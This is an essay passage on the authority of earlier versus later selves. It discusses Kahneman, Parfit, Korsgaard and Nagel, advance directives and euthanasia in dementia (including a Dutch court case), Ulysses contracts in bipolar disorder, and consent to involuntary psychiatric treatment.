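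Kahneman had earlier claimed that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed measures of how happy they are from moment to moment. He and Riis withdrew that claim because memories guide decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives. They still wanted researchers to measure both life evaluations and momentary happiness, because the two can differ. In a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, but reported slightly better moods during the day. Kahneman and Riis gave no general rule for which one counts as well-being when the two differ.

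By 2018, Kahneman was saying that people don't want to be happy in his original sense and care more about being satisfied with the lives they remember. Four years later he said it had been awkward to have a theory of well-being that didn't match what people wanted for themselves. He had been baffled and had moved on to other problems without adopting life satisfaction instead. People's wishes may be more divided than he suggested. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred London students to choose, about 40% preferred to be happy from day to day. What people want also doesn't make their memories more accurate, and most of the students in the cold-water experiment were wrong about which trial had caused more discomfort.

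### A forgotten operation and a hard winter

Suppose a patient has to choose between two equally effective operations, and she will be awake for both. One involves an hour of agony, after which a drug will erase her memory of it. The other involves five minutes of moderate pain that she will remember. If only remembered pain counted, she should choose the hour of agony, but hardly anyone would advise that. The next day she might say that it had been nothing, but she couldn't know, because she wouldn't remember it. Velleman and Alexandrova can both accept this. Velleman holds that later events can't change how well off a person was at an earlier time, and neither can forgetting.

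Memory still matters to the choice. If remembering the five minutes would give the patient nightmares for years, the forgotten hour might be the better option. The sum of moments can include those nightmares, since they are also experiences.

It has more trouble with a hard period that someone later comes to value. Suppose that Ruth stayed at the cottage after all, and that in her first winter there she kept a diary and rated most evenings 3 out of 10. She was cold and lonely, and passed the time by learning to design gardens, which later became her job. Ten years on, she says she is glad of that winter. The sum counts the winter as a loss and her enjoyment of the work as a gain. Velleman would add that the winter has a place in her life that it would have lacked if she had learned the same things later on a pleasant evening course. A defender of the sum might reply that we are really imagining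 how proud she feels now, which would raise her later ratings. We could stipulate that the ratings are equal in both versions, but it is hard to be confident about our intuitions in such an artificial case. (If Ruth is glad of the winter only because of the friends she has made since, that is a further complication.)

Whoever is right about the sum, Ruth needn't be mistaken about how the winter felt. She can reread her diary, agree that the evenings were miserable, and still think the winter was worth having. The diary would be evidence against her only if she claimed to have enjoyed those evenings.

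Alexandrova suggests that an interviewer could go through a person's moment-by-moment ratings with them and let them revise the overall score in light of what they value. A student from the cold-water experiment would then see that the longer trial had involved more pain, and might switch to the shorter one. But he might say that he would accept thirty more seconds of pain to have the better memory. His ratings record only how each second felt, so they couldn't prove him wrong or settle who should decide what the longer trial was worth.

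## Is the later self the same person as the earlier one?

If Ruth decides at thirty-seven to sell the cottage, nobody will accuse her of wronging the woman who bought it. People are entitled to drop their own plans, cancel their own orders and release others from promises made to them, but not to do these things on a stranger's behalf. One possible explanation is that the later Ruth may overrule the earlier one simply because she is the same person, two years older.

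Identity also seems to explain why the earlier Ruth may impose burdens on the later one, or accept them for her sake. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) sets out a traditional defence of such sacrifices, based on compensation. An unpleasant hour at the dentist makes sense because the person in the chair is the one who will keep the teeth. If someone suffers for a stranger's benefit, the benefit may outweigh the suffering, but it doesn't compensate the person who suffered.

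Both thoughts look more doubtful if the relation between the earlier and later Ruth is a matter of degree, or if identity is not what we really care about. Derek Parfit argued for both of these claims.

### Continuity and connectedness

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit contrasts two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact, separate from the facts about a person's body and mind, and any future person must be either wholly me or not me at all. On the Complex View, which Parfit accepts, identity just consists in bodily and psychological continuity. He compares personal identity to the survival of a nation. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted the English people and their political system, there is no further fact to discover about whether the nation survived.

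Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) defines psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological connections, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, desire or character trait. There may be thousands of these connections or only one. Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

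Ruth remembers much of yesterday, yesterday she remembered much of the day before, and so on back to her seventh birthday. This chain makes her psychologically continuous with the girl she was then. But she may remember only the cake from that day, and she has few of that girl's beliefs or plans, so the two are only weakly connected.

Identity can't consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. But strong connectedness can hold between each day and the next without holding across twenty years. Parfit's psychological account of identity therefore uses continuity, which is transitive. It also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause, and that nobody else be continuous with the original person in the same way.

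The last condition matters because of an imaginary operation in which someone's brain is split and each half goes into a new body. Two people wake up, both with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original person, since there are two of them, and there is no reason to pick one over the other, so Parfit concludes that neither is. But if only one half had survived, most of us would say the patient had survived, and it is hard to believe that the other half surviving too makes the outcome as bad as death. Parfit infers that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which the patient has with both people despite being identical to neither.

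Nobody's life branches like this, but the argument bears on ordinary lives because connectedness fades in them. Parfit thinks this fading can make it rational for a person to care less about a distant part of their future. If I will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, I may care less about the second. An opponent might say that all parts of my future are equally mine. Parfit replies that, in one sense, all my relatives are equally my relatives, including the birds outside my window, but my cousins could hardly use this to demand the same inheritance as my children. "Equally mine" therefore proves little, but the reply doesn't establish that I should care less about the later pain. Someone who thinks that the later pain will hurt just as much, and that they will be the one who feels it, may not be persuaded.

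The two Ruths are close together in time. Parfit says that a person's connections to themselves next year may not be much weaker than their connections to themselves next month, so his theory applies more to Ruth at seventy-five than at thirty-seven. Time is only a rough guide to the strength of these connections, though, because he notes that old men can be closer to themselves in childhood than to themselves in youth.

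### The Russian and his wife

Parfit's best-known example of a divided life concerns a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man asking for her consent as only his "corrupted later self".

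In middle age he does lose his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that he can't release her. She may feel she has obligations to two different people, and that helping the man in front of her would betray the young man she married.

We usually think that a promise no longer binds us if the person who received it releases us. There are exceptions. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, however much I beg, you may ignore my begging because addiction clouds my judgment. But the Russian is in sound mind, and his wife doesn't think otherwise. Parfit concludes that she can consider herself still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, he isn't the person who received the promise. Her promise would then be like one we made to someone who has since died, that we would look after his children. Nobody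 can release us from that promise.

People could disown their past in this way to escape blame. A man who robbed a bank in the morning could blame an earlier self that afternoon. Parfit replies that people can tell when such talk is insincere, and that the wife isn't talking this way for convenience. She loves the young man and feels that he is gone. Her feeling makes her loyalty easy to understand, but it falls short of a reason for thinking that his wishes should still control the land.

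### Whom an earlier self can bind

The psychological distance between the two selves prevents the middle-aged man from releasing his wife from her promise, but it also makes it harder for the young man to bind him. Parfit notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but that I may be able to commit only my present self to helping. Beck (1989) uses this point against the example in *Parfit and the Russians*, arguing that if the later Russian is a new self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance.

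One possible answer is that the later man is heir to the estates only because the law treats him as the same person as the young man. It would be inconsistent for him to claim the land on that basis and also say he is a different person who isn't bound by the young man's signature.

Beck's point that the wife has aged too is harder to answer. Parfit says that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago. If two decades have weakened the husband's connection to the young socialist, they have probably also weakened the wife's connection to the bride who made the promise, and with it the promise itself. Parfit could reply that her ideals, unlike her husband's, haven't changed. But some of the husband's memories, traits and projects have survived, and Beck argues that he should keep some entitlement to release her. That leaves her with a partial obligation and him with a partial right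 to cancel it, and Beck says we can only guess whether these balance out.

Weak connectedness also limits what a later self can do on an earlier self's behalf. Parfit imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit suggests that the old man may no longer deserve punishment, because he is like an accomplice who had little to do with the crime. If so, the old man also seems badly placed to apologise on the young man's behalf, and his verdict on the brawl is closer to criticism of another person than to self-criticism. The verdict may still be a good one, since a person can have evidential authority about someone else's choice, as Ruth's neighbour did when he knew about the train.

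It doesn't follow that an earlier self may treat a distant later one as it likes. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may kill him painfully in fifty years and hardly caring. On Parfit's view, we can't always call such a boy irrational, but we can say he is acting wrongly, because he is imposing on his future self a risk that it would be wrong to impose on anyone else. Future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", so somebody needs to protect their interests. Parfit accepts that this strengthens the case for stopping the boy by force, but he adds that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders often can't tell what is a mistake.

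So weaker connectedness can give the later self a stronger moral claim against harm, like the claim other people have. But this gives the later self only limited standing. My duty not to poison my neighbour, for example, doesn't require me to choose a career that suits his tastes.

### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard disagrees with Parfit about what unifies a person. She grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes me the person who will occupy my body later, but argues that I still have practical reasons to regard that person and myself as one agent.

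She begins with what makes someone one person at a single moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of a patient's brain, and one such patient reached out to hug his wife with one arm and tried to fend her off with the other. Any conflict between the halves has to be resolved, because they share one body. The same goes for anyone's conflicting desires. When people deliberate, they think of themselves as choosing between their desires, for reasons they accept, rather than waiting to see which desire wins.

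Most of what people choose also takes time. When Ruth plants an apple tree, she is counting on someone to prune it and pick the apples, and a friendship or a career needs far more cooperation between earlier and later selves. Korsgaard concludes that we can't make clear sense of a merely present self that has its own interests and must decide whether to cooperate with later selves. On her account, you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead.

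She therefore prefers to compare a person to a state rather than a nation. A nation, in Parfit's sense, is a people with a shared history, and it may gradually become something else. A state is a group of citizens who have adopted a way of making decisions and resolving conflicts, and they need to know whose decisions count. The comparison explains well why the two Ruths can't act independently. It is less help when they disagree, because a life can be unified under different rules about which self decides. A state can act as a unit whether its laws are easy to repeal or entrenched for a generation. In the same way, a person can have a unified life whether they keep to old resolutions or revise them freely.

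Korsgaard does give one reason to distinguish between changes of mind. She thinks that beliefs and desires are more truly a person's own if the person arrived at them or endorsed them than if they merely arose. Someone can change drastically and remain the same person in the sense that matters if the change was their own doing, but not if a surgeon rewired them against their will. By this test, it matters whether the Russian argued himself out of socialism or just got used to a comfortable life. But he could have slid into his new outlook and then endorsed it on reflection, which would also make it his own. Korsgaard also leaves open what to say about people whom tragedy or trauma has changed.

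### Persons extended in time

Some philosophers hold that a person extends through time much as a road extends through space. On this view, called perdurantism, Ruth is a whole life that may last eighty years, and Ruth at thirty-five and Ruth at thirty-seven are two of its parts, or stages. A natural conclusion is that neither stage should have the final say, and that an adviser should serve the whole person.

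But the whole person can't easily guide action. *Prudence and Perdurance*, which defends this view of persons, points out that a whole life contains stages that want something and stages that want its opposite. Ruth, taken as a whole, both wants solitude and doesn't. The paper therefore attributes reasons for action to short-lived stages that last long enough to deliberate and act.

This raises the question of why one stage should care about the others. The paper gives the example of Jeremy, a thirteen-year-old who doesn't care what happens to him at eighty-nine, and argues that his desires still give him a reason to care. Anyone who wants to sit down relies on a slightly later stage to do the sitting, so each stage has some interest in how the next one fares, and the reasons can pass down the chain. One of the arguments for this relies on a version of Desire Reflection, which is hardest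 to accept when a person's values will change without their learning anything. The paper concludes only that Jeremy has a reason to promote some part of his older self's well-being, which doesn't show that he has a reason to adopt his older self's opinions.

### Reasons that hold at every time

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel defends prudence without relying on the chain of desires. He argues that reasons are timeless. If Ruth will need firewood in January, she has a reason to order it in October, even if she is warm and doesn't yet desire it. If reasons existed only while a person had the matching desire, Ruth might have no reason to prepare for a need she fully expects, and might even have reason to do something now that she will later have reason to undo. Nagel thinks this would treat her future as less real than her present, when the present is only one time among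 others.

Firewood is an easy case because Ruth in October agrees that it will be good to be warm in January. Nagel also considers a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. He might consider those later values worthless and refuse to let them influence him. Or he might treat both sets of values as preferences, accept the general principle that people should live in the style they choose, and make sure a respectable middle age remains possible.

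Both responses are compatible with timeless reasons. In the first, the young man takes his present values to be correct for every period of his life, including the period when he will reject them. In the second, he accepts a timeless principle that each period's preferences count. So even if Nagel is right that the date of a reason makes no difference, the young man still has to decide what his later values give him reason to do.

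Parfit argues that if he thinks ideals can be better or worse justified, he can't be fully neutral between his present and future ideals, because he would have to give what he considers contemptible the same weight as what he considers worthwhile. If he expects to grow wiser, he should defer to his later view, but then he has in effect already adopted it. He may equally expect to get worse. Parfit mentions poets whose selections of their own poems get worse with each edition.

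Neutrality about desires also gives the past more weight than most people would accept. Parfit imagines someone who spends fifty years trying to save Venice, contributes regularly to a fund for it, and wants the city saved whether or not he goes on caring. Then a new passion takes over and he loses interest. If the timing of his desires doesn't matter and long-lasting ones count for more, fifty years of caring about Venice may outweigh anything he will want in the few years he has left, in which case he should keep contributing. A defender of neutrality could reply that past desires don't count because they are past, but would then be admitting that timing matters.

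Brink's version of temporal neutrality avoids the problem by applying to benefits and harms rather than desires as such. It requires equal concern for every part of a person's life but leaves open whether their good consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or something more objective. Ruth's earlier and later selves may disagree about that. An adviser who cares equally about her thirties and her seventies still needs to know whether a quiet year in the country is good for her.

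### Two orders from one general

Suppose the Simple View is true, and Ruth at thirty-seven is fully the same person as the woman who bought the cottage. Then the decision to buy it, the money she spent and her later complaint are all hers. But because "I should buy it" and "I should have stayed" are both Ruth's judgments, the fact that the second is hers gives it no more authority than the first.

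An example from Parfit illustrates this, although he uses it to make a point about promises. A general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. Later he tells them to forget the first order and retreat. The troops should retreat because he is still in command, and an army can't function if its commander can't respond to events. The reason can't be that the second order came from their general, because the first one did too.

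People may need a similar rule that puts the present self in charge, since only the present self can act. It would explain why Ruth can sell the cottage at thirty-seven, just as she could buy it at thirty-five, and why the rule is harder to apply to someone with dementia, who may no longer be able to take charge. But a general has the right to order a retreat even when it is foolish, so his right to give the order doesn't make the attack a mistake. Likewise, Ruth's right to sell doesn't show that she was wrong to buy. The rule also doesn't help her adviser in the spring, when the present Ruth wants the cottage and the later Ruth, who will wish she had stayed in the flat, can't yet make any decisions.

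## Can earlier wishes bind a later self who disagrees?

Ruth can sell the cottage without anyone's permission because nobody doubts that she is able to decide. When someone's ability to decide is in doubt, doctors and judges sometimes have to choose between that person's earlier and later wishes. Some people prepare by writing an advance directive, a set of instructions for their treatment if they can no longer decide for themselves. A conflict arises when the patient, by then confused but still able to talk, seems to want something else.

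### Margo

Doctors can respect a patient's autonomy by following a decision she made earlier in anticipation of her present condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this precedent autonomy. Its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who discussed a woman called Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo had Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who visited her found her remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after getting dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to give her antibiotics.

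Dworkin thinks Margo's directive should be followed. He holds that a competent person has the right to shape her own life, including its last stage, even if she will want something different when it comes. He also argues that following the directive is better for Margo. People have experiential interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and critical interests in the things they think make a life good, such as achievements, relationships and living up to their ideals. Margo no longer has a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin relies on the last one she had. As *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* summarises his position, it would be cruel to put her through a chapter of life she did not want to lead, even if she has forgotten why.

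The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that if patients with incurable dementia are enjoying their lives, we should ignore their earlier wishes. She argues that healthy people often have a poor idea of what living with dementia will be like. She also denies that privacy or dignity can matter to the well-being of a patient who can no longer care about them. Her point about prediction is strong if Margo signed because she expected to be miserable, but weaker if she dreaded being cheerful and uncomprehending, since that is what happened.

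The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two. She argues that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, meaning they can say what is good about those things and accept that they might be mistaken. In her view, these patients' present values have authority even if they have no view of their lives as a whole. Others should turn to a patient's former values only when the patient loses the ability to value. In later work, Jaworska required even less, only the ability to care about something in a sustained way.

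One of her examples reverses Margo's situation. Mr O'Connor was deeply religious and thought it unacceptable to hasten death for any reason. Alzheimer's disease damaged his capacity for complex reasoning, and his beliefs faded. He is now grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. Here the earlier self wants treatment to continue, so anyone who sided with Dworkin because they sympathised with Margo's wish to die should check whether they would also let Mr O'Connor's former beliefs decide his treatment.

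### Values a person can no longer reconsider

Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about when a patient's present outlook loses its authority, but both give all the authority to one outlook at a time. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines Ms Bell, who has dementia and delights in giving family heirlooms to her neighbours. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. Suppose that at eighty-five she still cares about making people happy, but that by eighty-eight she can't care about anything in Jaworska's sense. On Jaworska's account, keeping the heirlooms in the family does not benefit Ms Bell at eighty-five but becomes good for her again at eighty-eight. It is hard to see why her old wish should stop mattering and then matter again.

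Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately and asking whether the person is answerable for dropping it. People are answerable if they can still understand what they used to value and why, so that it makes sense to ask what changed their mind. They needn't have made a deliberate decision. On this test, Parfit's Russian nobleman has revised his values even if his socialism simply faded, because he can still understand what he once saw in it. If Mr O'Connor can't understand his former faith, then the disease removed it and he didn't revise it, so it still has some bearing on what is good for him.

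A scholar with dementia may have lost interest in his last book and come to love sitting with his family. Franklin-Hall would have the family respect both his earlier and his present wishes by finishing the book and keeping him company. He thinks that destroying the manuscript would harm the scholar even if the scholar never noticed. Someone who agrees has a reason to reject Dresser's view that only present concerns matter.

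When the two sets of wishes conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the patient as she was just before her illness, showing her how she lives now, and asking what she would want if she were about to take her impaired self's place. After watching the contented Margo for a week, the healthy Margo might withdraw the directive, or she might be more certain of it than ever. The earlier self still decides, but only after seeing what her later life is like. Franklin-Hall argues that she should decide because only the unimpaired person can consider both points of view. In practice, a relative has to guess what she would say, and relatives who are tired or want an inheritance may guess badly.

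The argument concerns what is good for patients, and Franklin-Hall deliberately leaves aside who has the right to decide. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends such a right for the later self, arguing that people with dementia keep some claim to present autonomy because it gives them a sense of liberty. A patient who pushes a needle away may have this claim even if she is wrong about what is good for her.

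### The coffee in The Hague

In 2016 a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Buijsen describes the case in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. The woman's mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined not to do the same. Shortly after her diagnosis she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. About a year before her death she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right", and at her request.

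She told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a home. She often told her family that she wanted to die, but not now. When she went into a home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. One doctor who saw her there thought she seemed cheerful. When the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered more than once that it wasn't that bad yet.

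The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors. Then, with the knowledge of the woman's husband and daughter, she put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. She woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug.

A euthanasia review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules because the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and she should have stopped when the patient resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded her for not even trying to discuss the plan with the patient, since people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia. A higher board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then charged her, with murder as the alternative charge, but asked the court not to punish her. The court in The Hague ruled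 that she had acted with due care. It reasoned that a directive for people who can no longer decide would be useless if doctors had to get them to confirm it.

In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that judgment, and in a separate ruling it quashed the warning. The court held that doctors may follow a written request that specifically covers advanced dementia, and may interpret it in light of other evidence about what the patient meant. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. What she says after losing the ability to form a will on the matter does not automatically cancel the request, but it can still stop the doctor from going ahead, for instance if it shows that her condition isn't the one she wrote about. The court also accepted that a doctor may have reason to give a sedative beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

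A contented patient's behaviour can count as evidence that her directive doesn't apply, even when her words no longer count as a decision. This is reasonable for someone who can report how she feels but can't weigh up her future, but it fits the patient in the Dutch case less well because she had reserved the choice of moment for herself. Her "not now" may have been the answer her directive required people to wait for. The lower court rejected this reading because the directive would then have announced only that she might ask later. The Supreme Court treated her move to the nursing home as the moment she had chosen. Buijsen notes that nobody established why she had added the words about her own choice, and criticises the court for ignoring the human rights treaties that bind the Netherlands.

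Between 2012 and 2019, Dutch doctors reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia and relied on a written directive in only 14 of them. DutchNews.nl reported in *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) that the guidance for doctors became less strict after the ruling.

### Tied to the mast

Unlike Margo, someone with bipolar disorder usually recovers from an episode of mania or depression and can tell the doctors whether they were right. They may also have been through several episodes before. This makes it easier to plan for the next one. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a person who signs such a directive agrees in advance to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis, and can't withdraw the agreement during the kind of crisis it covers. A representative of the treatment team signs it too. Dutch law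 has provided for these directives since 2008. People also call them Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them not to release him however much he begged.

Ulysses' crew knew which of his orders to follow, but some cases are less clear. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about self-command in the 1980s, considered a pregnant woman who asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour, even if she asks for it then. Her authentic request could be the one she makes calmly beforehand or the one she makes when she knows how much labour hurts. During labour she isn't ill or deluded, and she has better evidence about the pain than she had before.

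Pettigrew describes a "true self" approach to temptation, on which only some of a person's preferences are really theirs and the rest have no authority. This would settle Schelling's question if we could identify the true self without first deciding which self to side with. On another approach, people should choose the plan they now like best and stick to it. Pettigrew objects that anyone who could plan their whole life would then have to follow that plan even if their values changed.

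In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report an online survey of 932 people in Britain with the illness. Of these, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea and 90 (10%) did not. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. One respondent wrote of wanting to die when depressed but not when well.

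Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% thought that their judgment in a crisis could be valid. One enjoyed being manic, was productive then, and considered depression far more destructive, but expected a psychiatrist to insist on treating both. Another wrote that even when mad, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". The first was claiming evidential authority for the manic self, while the second was claiming standing, which doesn't depend on the decisions being good.

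Support may be lower among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 6% of those on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. People are also more likely to fill in a long questionnaire when they are fairly well, so we may learn little from the results about what they would say during a crisis.

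Even so, the supporters' main reason was that they thought they would be unable to make the decision properly when the time came, not simply that they had signed first. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes a more demanding kind of contract, which staff would enforce even though the patient was probably still legally competent. Such a contract would need a different defence, because a competent patient who refuses may just have changed her mind.

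Greater lucidity can't fully explain why earlier wishes would bind a later self either. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) imagines a creature that is confused for nearly its whole life and happily wears a red hat. During five lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure what they should do. I suspect most people would give back the hat, since the lucid creature won't be there to feel demeaned. The person with bipolar disorder, however, will be lucid again after the episode and will have to live with the debts or the damaged marriage.

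### Thanks afterwards

Many psychiatric patients have signed nothing in advance. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the thank-you theory of civil commitment, the legal process for putting someone in a mental hospital against their will. His test, quoted in Robitscher's review of his monograph, is whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness and suffering would give up some freedom in that institution for treatment with a known range of results. The illness must be serious and reliably diagnosed, the patient's refusal must be incompetent, and the institution must be decent. Stone wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law.

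Despite its name, the test depends on what a reasonable person would accept, not on whether the patient ever says thank you, so a patient who stayed angry for the rest of her life wouldn't show that the commitment had been wrong. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) tried to rely on the actual person's consent. As Van De Veer (1979) quotes her principle in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, the subject may consent before or after the interference, or be disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. That last condition covers people who never say anything, which brings back some of the guesswork that actual consent was meant to avoid.

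Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent on Friday could remove a right that a person had the previous Monday. Chwang replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this afterwards as well as before. This is different from gratitude. If a prankster throws my bag into a river and I then learn that there was a scorpion in the bag, I may be glad he did it and still claim compensation.

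A patient might also die before she has a chance to consent. Chwang answers that if we judge doctors by what they could reasonably expect, her death doesn't make the treatment wrong. By the same standard, we wouldn't blame a surgeon who was tricked into believing the patient had agreed. But whether doctors can reasonably expect consent depends largely on how often patients later approve.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. After three months, researchers interviewed 1,353 of them and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (wrong) to 10 (right). A majority, 847 (62.6%), gave a score above 5. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%) than among the others (64.6%). If all 677 patients who missed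 the interview had disapproved, the overall figure would be 42%, and if all of them had approved, it would be 75%. About half of the eligible patients had declined to join the study.

Other studies vary even more. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* describes an English study in which 40% of those interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified. Patients who accept that they needed hospital also aren't always glad they were admitted. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased they had been admitted.

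According to *Attitudes of Nurses and Hospitalized Patients about the Rights of Psychiatric Clients*, a 1999 study found that 52% of patients who had denied needing to be in hospital later said that it had been necessary. The other 48% were not persuaded, even after treatment. These figures give some support to the idea that many refusals come from the illness, but a doctor who justified every admission by predicting the patient's later approval would often be wrong.

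### Approval that the treatment produced

A patient may approve of her treatment because it restored her judgment, because weeks of medication and talks with staff wore down her resistance, or because she thinks agreeing will get her home sooner. In the European study, 11% of those interviewed were still in hospital. If approval is enough to justify treatment, a hospital could justify any treatment by getting patients to approve of it afterward.

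Chwang accepts that brainwashed consent is worthless, but points out that this is equally true of consent given beforehand. Parents also teach children the values by which the children later approve of their upbringing, and we don't usually call that cheating. On his view, approval doesn't count if its cause bypassed the person's rational faculties, though he admits that he leaves the details open.

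A patient's later approval of psychiatric treatment is hard to judge, because a drug doesn't work by giving her reasons. If that disqualified her approval, no medicated patient could endorse her treatment, however clearly she was thinking. Franklin-Hall's idea of answerability suggests a better test. A recovered patient should be able to remember or understand why she refused, say what she now thinks was wrong with those reasons, and criticise parts of her treatment without fear of the staff. A patient who can only repeat that the doctors knew best hasn't shown that she has reconsidered her refusal.

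Even undistorted approval may not justify everything others do to a person's body. Chwang considers a seducer who ignores women's refusals because he can predict they will consent afterwards. Most people think this is still rape. Chwang says that if they are right, sex is a special case in which a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues more broadly that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. Sun doubts that earlier or later consent can override this. A forced injection might then need some other justification, such as the patient's inability to decide or the danger she is in.

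### The same patient before and after

Self-binding directives rely on a person's wishes before an episode of illness, and the thank-you theory relies on her approval afterwards. She may be well at both times and hold the same view. Both the directive and the later approval count because she could think the matter over and will have to live with the results of treatment or of going without it, not because of when she expressed them. A patient with dementia will not recover, so her doctors may have to consult the wishes she expressed years ago, and she experiences the treatment when she can no longer explain what she once wanted.

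Suppose Ruth had signed a paper in the spring telling her adviser to ignore any later wish to sell the cottage. At thirty-seven she asks for help selling it. She remembers what she liked about solitude and can explain why she has had enough of it. She is also the one who will spend next winter there if nobody helps. The adviser would have no good reason to hold her to the paper, even though she signed it with a clear head.

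## Who should judge a choice that changes what a person values?

At thirty-seven, Ruth can remember why she liked solitude, and at thirty-five she had a fair idea of what a quiet life in the country would be like. With some choices, the earlier self knows much less. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of deciding doesn't work for certain choices, because people can't know beforehand what one of the options is like and because taking it will change what they care about.

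When Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he had been struggling with such a choice for over a decade: whether to adopt a child. A child would leave him less time for his friends, which he would dislike if his values stayed the same. But he had watched some of his friends become parents and start to value time with their child more than time with their friends, without liking their friends any less. If the same happened to him, his new values would suit life as a parent better than his present ones, so he had to work out which values to decide by.

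### The vampire and the parent

Paul's argument involves two kinds of change, and Friedman (2015) quotes Paul's definitions of both in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having an experience of that kind. It is personally transformative if it changes their point of view enough to substantially alter their core preferences or their sense of what it is like to be themselves. A first taste of Vegemite is only epistemically transformative, since it teaches people what Vegemite tastes like without changing their plans. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways.

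Her book opens with an invented case in which you can become a vampire. Everyone you know who has done it is delighted and urges you to join them, but they can't explain what it is like to someone who is still human. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as a guide because they now judge as vampires. If the thought of drinking blood disgusts you, hearing that you would soon stop minding may not reassure you.

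Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. The standard theory of choice requires a person to assign a utility to each possible outcome. How much someone would value being a parent depends largely on what it would be like for them. Paul argues that they can't know this until they become one, so they can't assign parenthood a utility beforehand. In an interview with The Good Men Project, she contrasts this with choosing a flavour of ice cream, where the theory works well.

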